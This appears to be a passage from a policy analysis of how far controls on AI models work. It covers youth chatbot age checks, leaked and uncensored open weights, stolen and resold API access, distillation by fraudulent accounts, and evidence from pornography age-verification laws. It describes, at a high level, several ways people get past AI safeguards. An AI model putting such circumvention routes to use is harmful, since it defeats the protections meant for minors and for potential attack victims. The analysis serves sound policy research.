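New York's S9051B, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, focuses on what chatbots may do with minors. It bans 12 broad categories of feature, including those that present the chatbot as human, encourage self-harm or involve lewd conversation. Providers must offer several ways to establish age, at least one without a government document, and must delete the age data afterwards. Each violation can cost up to $25,000, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

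Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that it was unclear where ordinary responsiveness ended and banned behaviour began. An accurate age check wouldn't settle that. If a chatbot asks a 14-year-old how their exam went, the provider has to decide whether it is making polite conversation or acting as a friend before knowing how a court will interpret the law.

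### Verified users who misuse their access

A confirmed birth date shows whether a user is old enough under these laws, but a confirmed name gives OpenAI only part of what it needs to know about a request for an exploit. Many people who abuse their employer's systems have a genuine passport, a real job and no record of wrongdoing. A name helps investigators and may deter people who fear getting caught, but it will have less effect on someone who expects their own government to protect them or who has used another person's documents.

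An honest applicant can also hand over their access after passing the check, although OpenAI forbids members from sharing or selling it. The hardware key stops a remote attacker who has tricked a member into revealing a password, but the member can lend the key, or stay signed in and pass on the answers. OpenAI then has to detect the change from how the account is used, with the same uncertainty about the user's purpose that led it to check identities.

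Age checks also have this weakness. An older sibling can take the selfie and give the phone back. On ChatGPT the mistake may last, because OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its user has verified their age. A 14-year-old who takes over an adult's verified account could talk about homework every evening without the system estimating their age again.

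## What escapes: released weights, resold access and copied models

Access to a model, its weights and its abilities can all leak, with different consequences. Access leaks when, for example, a teenager takes over an adult's verified account, even though the age check still works. Someone using another person's account can reach the model only until the host notices, whereas nobody can recall leaked weights. A company that trains its own model on a rival's answers gets no weights and no lasting access to the rival's model, but its own model may acquire some of the same abilities, and the company can release that model on its own terms.

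### Published, leaked and altered weights

Developers chose to publish most of the weights that are now public, often for commercial reasons. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. It still planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that other organisations could then host K3 on their own machines, which would help Moonshot compete with US companies that keep their weights private.

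The best-known leak began in February 2023, when Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files had already spread. In July it published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Meta had vetted the LLaMA applicants, but it gave each of them the whole model, so a single careless or disloyal recipient could leak it. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this in their trusted access programmes by keeping the weights and letting approved users send requests.

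Once weights are public, other people make versions without the safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers the model-hosting site Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It counts 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. Until November 2025, people published about 89 new originals a month. After somebody released a tool that automated the removal of safeguards, the rate rose to about 338.

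These numbers are approximate because a language model sorted the entries and nobody checked its work by hand. Each upload is also counted separately, so the same weights may appear more than once. About 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough for a laptop but far smaller than the leading models. Altered models don't always comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which 10a Labs cite, found that they complied with 74.1% of them.

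10a Labs conclude that taking down an original altered model does little to reduce supply, because other accounts have already copied each one an average of 2.4 times. But the copies are spread unevenly. One maker's 192 models account for about 1,800 of them, which leaves an average of fewer than two for each of the other originals, and some probably have none. Takedowns may therefore work quite well for obscure models, but probably not for popular ones.

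The people who repackage models may be easier to act against, because just three accounts produced 52% of the copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies, though 10a Labs says further copies survive elsewhere. Much of this work is automated, so other people could take it over.

Someone who wants attack code may not even need an altered copy. The US standards agency NIST found that the safeguards in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June 2026, allow it to help develop exploits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly met little interference from safeguards when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

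### Resold and stolen access

In January 2025 Microsoft made public its lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft said the group had used stolen keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's account, to reach AI models on its cloud service. The group sold this access, along with tools for making images the service should have blocked, including sexual images of celebrities. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February the company named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

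A stolen key defeats an identity check because the misuse appears under an innocent customer's name. But Microsoft still ran the models, so it could do much more than a developer whose weights have leaked. It could cancel the keys, study how the group had used them and go to court.

Resale has since become a business. In a September 2026 advisory on Chinese AI companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of "transfer stations", resellers that pass requests to US models from customers whom the US providers' regional rules exclude. They also make it harder to trace who sent a request. A host can learn little about a user's purpose from an account's history if many unrelated people use the account.

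Restricted models have leaked in this way too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced that only selected companies would receive it. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it saw. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating.

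About 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview at the time, but many more people could let an outsider in, including employees and contractors at each organisation and at Anthropic. Even so, only a handful of outsiders are known to have got in, and Anthropic could shut them out once it found them.

### Training on another company's model

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes leakage when a rival trains on a model's answers against the owner's wishes.

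In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so many of the accounts may not have looked unusual on their own. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and harvested its models' answers.

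Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators it linked to Alibaba, according to ThePrint. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, a rate that is much easier to spot.

Filters against dangerous content do little to prevent distillation, because most of the questions a rival sends to copy a model are ordinary ones about programming or reasoning. The rival also decides what its own model should refuse. Anthropic warns that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

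Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but the US agencies support the accusation and go further, naming six Chinese developers and calling distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies don't show how good the models would have been without distillation, and some of their details look doubtful. They say DeepSeek gathered data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

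They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in early June 2026, less than six weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3, and was offline for part of that time. Its answers could have improved K3 late in training, but they can hardly account for most of what K3 can do.

The agencies advise hosts to share information with one another, to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, and to subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected distillers. The last measure can harm innocent heavy users. Unlike someone whom a filter wrongly blocks, a programmer who is wrongly given worse answers may not realize it and may go on to use them.

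### How far open-weight models trail

How much all this matters depends partly on how good the freely available models are. The newest estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December. It measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days before publication. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

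Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking ability. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research group's findings, put that lag at six to seven months.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the US leader | 177 days |
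| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leading models since January | 4 months |

A single test can give a very different impression from Epoch AI's figure, which combines many. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Z.AI had trained the model specifically to find flaws. AISI cautions that its own simulated networks have no active defenders, and that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

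These estimates concern models that may need a lot of computing power. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a good home computer matched the leading models from up to a year earlier. Someone who wants to run a model privately at home therefore waits longer for the same capability than someone who can rent large machines.

### What the delay buys

A control on a hosted model holds back an ability only until an open-weight model matches it, and the delay starts again with each new hosted model. If open-weight models stay six months behind in hacking, criminals can always get an unguarded model about as good as the leading one was six months earlier. The few people with stolen access don't have to wait. Distillation may shorten the delay for everyone else, and Lawfare reports that Anthropic told US lawmakers this was one of its concerns about Alibaba.

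The Firefox web browser is an example of what defenders can do in the meantime. Its maker, Mozilla, had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to the model and partly to its engineers having become much better at directing such models and sorting the results.

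If an open-weight model able to find all 423 flaws appeared six months after Mythos Preview, Mozilla would have repaired 180 of them at its old pace of 30 fixes a month, leaving 243 for attackers to find. At April's pace, it would finish in one month, and users would have five months to install the updates. If the lag were three months, the old pace would leave 333 flaws, while April's pace would give users two months to update. Without any restriction, attackers could have started looking on the same day as Mozilla.

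The benefit depends on the defender having the model and enough staff to act on what it finds. A hospital with old software and no access to the model gets the same six months but may gain little from them.

Getting updates installed quickly matters as much as repairing flaws. Firefox's developers work in public, so a fix can become visible before users receive the update containing it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. If defenders spend the whole delay repairing flaws and none of it getting updates out faster, their repairs may help attackers.

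Developers of open-weight models can briefly delay releasing the weights. Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models. Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent flaws the partners find, but Mozilla's experienced team took a month to fix 423 flaws.

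A delay helps much less with harms that nobody can patch. Six months would be enough to update the software that screens DNA orders, but probably not to develop and stockpile a vaccine. A delay doesn't help people whose photographs end up in an undressing tool, because open-weight models have been good enough for that for years. A companion chatbot doesn't need a leading model either, so a 14-year-old could form the same attachment to one that runs on an old model.

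### Whether release makes other controls pointless

Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, argued in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That week the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had told organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren took the warning to mean that keeping offensive skills in friendly hands was no longer possible, and agreed. Price is no obstacle, since AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

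Most people, including many with bad intentions, still use hosted services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. The people behind them chose Claude although they could have downloaded a free model that nobody monitors. Presumably they thought Claude was better or easier to use, and if so, they lost a tool they preferred when Anthropic closed their accounts. The largest open-weight models also need a host, as Moonshot's trouble serving its own customers suggests, and that host can choose to run filters.

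This reply may be getting weaker. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Criminals could be drawn to these models for the same reasons as software companies.

The disagreement comes down to two quantities. Let *s* be the share of blocked attackers who switch to an open-weight model, and *q* the chance that this model does for them what the hosted one would have done. The control then prevents

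1 − *sq*

of the harm it would prevent if there were no alternative. If half of the attackers switch and the free model serves 60% of them, the control keeps 70% of its value. Uren's position amounts to saying that, for hacking, both numbers are close to one. For a new skill that no open-weight model has, *q* is near zero, and the control works however many people leave.

A similar comparison supports publishing weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They ask researchers to describe a specific threat, assess how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work, and then estimate what open models add. The misuse studies they reviewed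 provided too little evidence to make that estimate for most threats. Those studies covered much weaker models than GLM-5.3.

Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision, but it can mislead over a series of them, as Wallace and colleagues warned. If ten releases each raise a risk by 5%, no single increase looks alarming, but together they raise it by 63%. A developer that includes every earlier release in the baseline will also nearly always find that its own release adds little risk.

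Releasing a model's weights also helps defenders, and any estimate of the marginal risk has to include that benefit. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to the company's head, Clem Delangue. He says that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety group SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. The Firefox example fits both views, since Mozilla moved very quickly but most organisations don't have its engineers.

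### Finding out where misuse happens

Existing data aren't enough to determine *s* and *q*. Anthropic sees the people who misuse Claude, but not those who never tried it or what its banned users did next. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built on altered models on the code-sharing site GitHub and classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious, but a published program may have no users and no victims. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of cybercrime, identified some 11,000 altered models, but this too is mainly evidence about supply.

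Casper and colleagues' finding about synthetic child abuse material points to altered open-weight models, but the Grok episode, which also involved sexual images, happened on a hosted service. A control on only the weights or only the service would leave much of this abuse untouched.

Better evidence would come from tracing harms back to the models used. Police and security firms investigating a break-in could record which model the attacker used, whether it was hosted, whether anyone had altered it, and whether a hosted service had refused the attacker first. Refusals followed by success on an open-weight model would support Uren's view. If attackers mostly gave up after a refusal, or used a hosted model throughout, the case for filters would be stronger. Hosts could help by telling investigators when they ban someone, so that investigators can check whether the same operation continues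 without the host's service.

Release dates offer another way to test whether controls on hosted models prevent attacks. If the kinds of attack that GLM-5.3 makes easier became more common soon after Z.AI published the model's weights, but not when hosted models gained the same skill, then the hosted controls had been preventing some attacks. If those attacks never became more common, something other than the lack of a capable model may have been stopping the attackers.

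## How many users get around a control or leave for an unguarded service

Nobody yet knows what share of blocked AI users switch to an unguarded model. Researchers have measured similar behavior in response to age checks on pornography sites, with much better data than exist for any control on AI. Someone who faces an age check can pass it, get around it, go to a site without one, or give up. Most of these sites are free and offer much the same thing, so users lose very little by leaving. The figures may therefore be close to a worst case for controls on AI.

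### Where 100 hours of viewing went

Twenty-five US states have passed laws since 2023 requiring pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the most visited site, responded in almost all of these states by blocking all visitors. Its two largest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, kept operating without age checks. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) used the blocks to study what Pornhub's audience did next.

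The researchers had browsing records for 2022 to 2024 from about 550,000 devices whose owners had let the research firm Comscore install tracking software. Comscore assigns each device a fixed home location, so a visit from a home in Texas still counts as Texan when a VPN makes it appear to come from Canada. For each state where Pornhub was blocked, the researchers compared devices there with devices in states where it was still open, from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after it. Any nationwide change, such as a seasonal one, would affect both groups and cancel out.

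In the second month after a block, time on Pornhub was down by 54%, but time on all adult sites was down by only 8% (between about 5% and 11%, allowing for statistical error). Measuring Pornhub alone would have made the laws look nearly seven times as effective as they were.

To explain the gap, Brown and colleagues sorted the 25 most popular sites by whether they had restricted access. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on these sites before the blocks, about 50 were on sites that never complied, and these hours did not change. Another 30 hours continued on the restricted sites, which the researchers attributed to VPNs. About 10 hours moved from restricted sites to non-compliant ones, almost all to XVideos and XNXX, and the last 10 hours stopped.

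The figure of 30 hours probably overstates VPN use. Comscore's data don't show whether a VPN was on, so Brown and colleagues counted all the time that remained on restricted sites as VPN use. On Pornhub, which let nobody in, 46% of the time remained. About 78% remained on the other restricted sites, some of which admit adults who prove their age. Brown and colleagues consider these lawful visits unimportant because they say Pornhub had the vast majority of the restricted sites' time, but by their own figures it had about 59%. Their data end in 2024, but they checked in May 2026 which sites were restricted, so a few sites may have added restrictions in between. None of this affects the total fall of 10 hours, which they measured directly.

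Lang, Listyg and colleagues found a similar pattern in Google searches (*Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, 2026). Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main compliant site had fallen by 51%, while searches for its main non-compliant rival had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. Google infers a searcher's state from their internet address, so these figures exclude people who had already switched on a VPN. They also don't measure how long anyone spent on a site.

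Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25. Madio and colleagues found that such sites did gain after the payment firms acted against Pornhub's owner, though its large rivals gained more. Users may have little reason to look further when two big sites stay open without checks.

### Whom the American figures leave out

The American study can't show how much the laws reduced children's access, because Comscore's panel contains only adults. Pornhub's block also turned away adults as well as children, whereas an age check is supposed to let adults through. The 10 hours that stopped are therefore mostly a side effect on adults, whom the laws were not meant to stop.

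The evidence about minors is indirect and mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 reduced their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may behave like them. But desktop viewing fell more in homes with children than in homes without, and children using the family computer probably accounted for some of that drop. Total viewing fell by 15% or less in every group the researchers examined.

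The panel misses much adult viewing too. The tracking software doesn't record private browsing windows, and in a British survey by Ofcom, 52% of active pornography users said they always use one. About 87% of the panel's devices were desktops or laptops, whereas Pornhub reports that about 92% of its US visits come from mobile devices. People who browse privately on a phone may respond differently.

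Eight weeks is also a short time. The fall in total viewing was about 3% in the first month and 8% in the second. It could have kept growing as habits changed, or shrunk as more people learned to use a VPN.

### What wider coverage would do

The 100 hours fit a simple formula. Let *c* be coverage, the share of all use that passes through the control. Of that use, let *b* be the share that continues despite the control and *d* the share that moves to an unguarded service. Total use then falls by

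*c*(1 − *b* − *d*).

In the American case, *c* is about 0.5, *b* about 0.6 and *d* about 0.2, so the reduction is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If coverage changed but *b* and *d* stayed the same, every 100 hours would divide as follows:

| Coverage | Already on unguarded sites | Continues despite the control | Moves to unguarded sites | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
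| 75% | 25 | 45 | 15 | 15 |
| 100% | 0 | 60 | 20 | 20 |

The last row can't be right, because it shows 20 hours moving to unguarded sites, which no longer exist under full coverage. If all of those hours stopped instead, the reduction would be 40%. If they all continued through VPNs, it would stay at 20%. The reduction from full coverage would therefore be two to four times that from half coverage, if nothing else changed.

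Setting up a VPN takes some effort, but it then works on every restricted site. Many people won't bother while half the market is unrestricted, but more will when only a tenth is. Coverage can also widen geographically. Americans can get around a state's rule by using a VPN to appear to be in another state. If every state had the same rule, they would have to appear to be abroad, which is no harder with most VPNs. The remaining unguarded sites might also become more popular, so *d* could rise before it fell.

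The alternative to wider coverage is a control that is harder to bypass. Brown and colleagues discuss having the phone tell adult sites its owner's age, which would work whether or not a VPN is on. Pornhub's owner favours this approach. It could end much of the VPN use, but some of those 30 hours might move to other sites instead of stopping. Of the hours that didn't continue on restricted sites, half moved and half stopped. If the VPN hours divided the same way, 15 more would stop, for a total of 25. People who set up a VPN to keep watching are probably keener than average, so the gain might well be smaller.

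### A third fewer visitors in Britain

Age checks are more widespread in Britain. XVideos and XNXX, which ignored the American laws, check ages there, as do all ten of the most popular sites. Many smaller sites still don't. Adults can also usually pass the check and continue to the site.

Ofcom tracked estimated daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites and found that the total fell by roughly a third after the checks began in July 2025. Visitors who moved between these sites would still be in the total, so the missing visitors must have stopped, cut down, gone somewhere that isn't classed as an adult site, or disappeared from the data.

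The last two possibilities make the figure hard to compare with the American one. Ofcom's supplier, Similarweb, can't see people who switched on a VPN before they started browsing. It also counts a person once for every site they visit in a day. If someone used to visit four sites and now proves their age to one and ignores the rest, that counts as three lost visitors, though the person may be watching as much as before. Brown and colleagues avoided both problems by measuring minutes on devices in known places.

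Some of the decline is probably real. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, 47% of adults said they had watched less pornography since the checks began. Some people may say this to such a charity even if it isn't true, and Ofcom doesn't claim that its own data show cause and effect.

Some people also moved to unguarded sites. Ofcom tracked 58 sites where it was clear whether they had age checks. Visitor numbers fell sharply at the sites that introduced checks and stayed about level overall at the 17 that never had them. But 10 of those 17 grew, one of them from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000.

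### Two counts of VPN users

According to Ofcom's July 2026 report, 2.2 million people in the UK use a VPN app each day, up from 1.2 million before the checks. Ofcom's earlier figures, reported by The Independent (2025), rose from about 650,000 to a peak of over 1.4 million in mid-August 2025, then fell to around 900,000 by November. That decline seemed to show that people had tried VPNs and mostly lost interest.

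The earlier figures use data from Apptopia, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act*, a reply to an information request, while the newer ones use data from Similarweb. Both firms estimate app use from samples. Apptopia's estimates imply a lasting increase of about 250,000 people by November, and Similarweb's an increase of a million. Ofcom now relies on Similarweb but hasn't explained why the two differ, so it would be wrong to conclude that people gave up VPNs in the autumn and took them up again in the spring.

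Neither series shows why people use a VPN or how old they are. Similarweb's count also covers only mobile apps, so it excludes VPNs on computers.

### What 701 children did

The best evidence on children comes from software that recorded what they did online. Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) covers 701 children aged 8 to 14, each tracked for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 54 (about 8%) opened a pornography site at least once. Half of those 54 reached only sites with age checks, while the rest, 4% of all the children tracked, reached at least one site without age checks and so most likely saw pornography.

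The median visit lasted five seconds, and 87% of visits lasted less than half a minute. Many of the children seem to have left when they met a check, or gone from site to site looking for one that would let them in.

A child can spend a long time on a site without getting past its age check, because some sites let anyone browse ordinary-looking pictures and require proof of age only when the visitor tries to play a video. Other sites show a blank page until the visitor proves their age. The children spent 11 hours 41 minutes in total on sites that showed pictures first and 5 hours 39 minutes on those that started with a blank page, although they visited both kinds about equally often.

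Five of the children had also taken part in an earlier round of the study, before the checks, and had visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub in the first round, for 26 minutes. In the second, he spent an hour across 25 sites, including 25 minutes on a single site without a check. The control on Pornhub worked in his case, but he may have seen as much pornography as before.

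Five children are far too few to generalise from, and Ofcom changed its recruitment between the rounds, so it doesn't compare the full groups. On an iPhone, turning on a personal VPN switches off the tracking software, so the study could miss children who used one to bypass the checks. The study also stops at age 14, just before the years when teenagers are most likely to look for pornography and to know how a VPN works.

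### Why one survey found 39% and another 5%

Surveys of British children seem to disagree widely about how many have got around an age check. For *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a study for the UK government, BMG Research asked 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026 whether they had ever got around one. It found that 39% said they had, and another 14% said they had tried and failed. In Ofcom's survey, only 5% of those aged 13 to 17 said they had got around one in the past 12 months.

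Most of the difference comes from what each survey counted as a check. BMG included boxes where users confirm they are old enough and forms where they enter a birth date, which anybody can defeat by lying. Ofcom asked about checks that involve a credit card, photo ID or a face scan. BMG also asked about a child's whole life, whereas Ofcom asked about one year.

BMG's more detailed answers bring the two results closer. About 24% of all the children had pretended to be someone old enough, most commonly by giving a false birth date. Within that group, 11% had used a relative's ID, 5% somebody else's, and 6% an altered image or disguise. If these groups didn't overlap, about 5% of all children had defeated a stronger check by impersonation at some time. Children can also evade checks by using settings or tools that make a device appear to be in a different country, and 10% of all children said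 they had done that. Some will have done both, so the share who had ever evaded a strong check was probably between 5% and 15%, which is compatible with Ofcom's 5% in a single year.

Many children have never had a strong check to evade, since only 45% of BMG's sample had encountered one. If Ofcom's 5% all came from a group of about that size, roughly one in nine of the children who encountered a strong check got around it during the year. This figure is rough because it combines two surveys, but it is a better guide than the 5% to what would happen if such checks became universal.

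Children may also hide what they have done. In BMG's survey, 4% of the whole sample did not report ever using a VPN when first asked, but later admitted using location-changing tools to get past a check. The later question came with a reminder that nobody else would see their answers. Ofcom warns that its own figure may also be too low because children may not admit what they have done.

Using a VPN isn't good evidence that a child is evading age checks. About a quarter of British children aged 11 to 17 have used one recently. They most often give privacy as the reason, and 43% of current users told BMG that a parent pays for their VPN. If the family's VPN runs on every device and connects through another country, a child could bypass British age checks without meaning to.

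More users may switch to a less guarded service than bypass a control. In BMG's sample, 37% had deliberately picked a website, app or game without an age check, and 34% had picked one whose check they expected to beat easily. The first group most often chose games and messaging, and only 21% of them wanted adult content. Some of the services they chose may never have needed a check, so these figures are better evidence of children's willingness to look for alternatives than of the resulting harm.

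### Australia's under-16 accounts

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required certain social media services to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Removing accounts turned out to be much easier than keeping children off the services. By mid-December, companies had cut off about 4.7 million accounts, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. But one child can have several accounts and open new ones.

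eSafety's *Early days Early Insights* (2026) compares surveys from just before the rules with others from March and April. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, which eSafety describes as a modest but statistically significant decline. About four in five of the children who would otherwise have had an account therefore still had one, if the rules caused the whole fall. More than 80% of children were still using social media in some form, according to Internet Retailing, and what they did offline had hardly changed.

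An earlier result looked better. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) gives eSafety's figures as 49.7% before the rules and 31.3% after. The two results have different baselines, so they must come from different samples or questions. The newer one deserves more weight because it comes from a study following more than 4,000 children, each with a parent, for over two years.

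Children needed little ingenuity to get around Australia's social media ban. MLex's *Australian social-media ban shows modest effect, age checks weak, report says* (2026) attributes the ban's modest effect largely to companies' failure to put effective age checks in place. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from March, describes services that let under-16s repeat the same check until they passed.

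Retries can greatly weaken a fairly good check. With the average error used earlier for facial age estimation, a 14-year-old has about a 30% chance of passing as 16 if the service adds no safety margin. With three attempts, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 66% if the errors are independent. They won't be entirely independent, since the face is the same each time, but a child can change the lighting, angle or their expression.

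British dating apps had a similar problem. Ofcom estimates, from a small sample, that about one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds spent time in December 2025 on dating services that had age checks. Weak checks and determined users both raise *b* in the coverage formula, but they need different remedies, because the company can fix a weak check itself.

Social media also differs from pornography in that a teenager who moves to another network alone finds few friends there, whereas a viewer loses nothing by changing sites. This should reduce displacement, but it also gives children a strong reason to keep their accounts if their friends have kept theirs. If enough children left at once, others might follow, but this had not happened after three months.

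### Casual users and determined ones

Age checks stop some people even when they are easy to get around. Any American adult could have got a VPN or visited XVideos, yet viewing fell by a tenth. In Britain, about half of the children who opened a pornography site never reached one that had no age check.

Controls tend to stop the people who care least about what is blocked. In Ofcom's tracking study, a tenth of the children who visited pornography sites accounted for 78% of the time spent there. Ofcom analysed one child separately because that child accounted for more than half of the group's total time. All of that child's visits were to seven sites without age checks. A control could therefore stop nine in ten of the children who visited pornography sites without affecting most of the viewing.

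How much it matters that some users get around a control depends on how the harm is spread. If each casual visit does a little harm, stopping the casual majority prevents much of it. A companion chatbot may be like this for most teenagers, who try it out of curiosity and might never form an attachment if a check stopped them on the first day. But the most serious harm probably falls on the few who talk to it for hours every night, and they have the strongest reason to find a way back to it.

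Casual users matter much less when the request is for attack code, so the number of people a filter turns away is a poor measure of the attacks it prevents. An amateur who gives up after a refusal might never have broken into anything, while a criminal who expects to earn thousands of dollars from a break-in will spend an afternoon finding another model.

### Open-weight models and foreign chatbots

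For AI, the formula has to allow for the quality of the alternative. Someone who leaves Pornhub for XVideos gets much the same thing, but someone who leaves a leading AI model may get a weaker one. Let *q* again stand for how much of the harm the alternative does, compared with the guarded service. The control then prevents

*c*(1 − *b* − *dq*)

of the total harm. In the earlier example of blocked attackers, half switched to an open-weight model that worked for 60% of them, and the control kept 70% of its value. That example assumed that nobody broke the control and that every attacker started on the guarded service. If 10% of attackers jailbreak the model, and only 60% of attackers use a guarded service in the first place, the filter prevents 0.6 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.3), or 36% of the harm. These numbers are invented, but they suggest how quickly moderate losses add up.

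*q* could be above 1 for companion chatbots. A 14-year-old who fails an age check might move to a chatbot run from another country that never mentions a crisis line and readily discusses sex. An hour there may do more harm than an hour on the original service. If 20% of teenagers bypass the check and 40% move to such a service, the check does no good overall when the alternative is twice as harmful, and it does net harm when the alternative is worse than that. A law that lets operators keep teenagers on a safer version, as California's does, should drive fewer of them to other services than a law that excludes them.

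People who run an open-weight model themselves need more effort to switch to it than they would to change pornography sites. Using a foreign chatbot takes only a web address. Another hosted service is therefore the easier alternative for a teenager, while open-weight models matter more to people with technical skill or something to hide. But someone can put an altered open-weight model behind a simple website, which removes most of the effort for everyone else.

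Attachment to a service encourages users to get around its controls rather than leave. Even on Pornhub, more of users' time stayed on the site, much of it probably through VPNs, than moved to free and open rivals. Users are probably even more attached to a companion chatbot that remembers months of conversation. A teenager who loses access to one may try harder to get back in, using an older sibling's face or a parent's account, than to start again with a new chatbot. For such services, bypass may be a bigger problem than users leaving for unguarded rivals.

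VPNs are less useful for getting around a rule that applies everywhere. They got users past Pornhub's block because the block depended on location. A chatbot company that checks ages only in New York, to comply with that state's law, will have the same weakness. OpenAI's checks for security researchers depend on the account and the capability requested, so appearing to be in another country doesn't get anyone past them. People have to borrow, buy or steal an approved account, which is harder to do on a large scale.

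### How to measure this for AI

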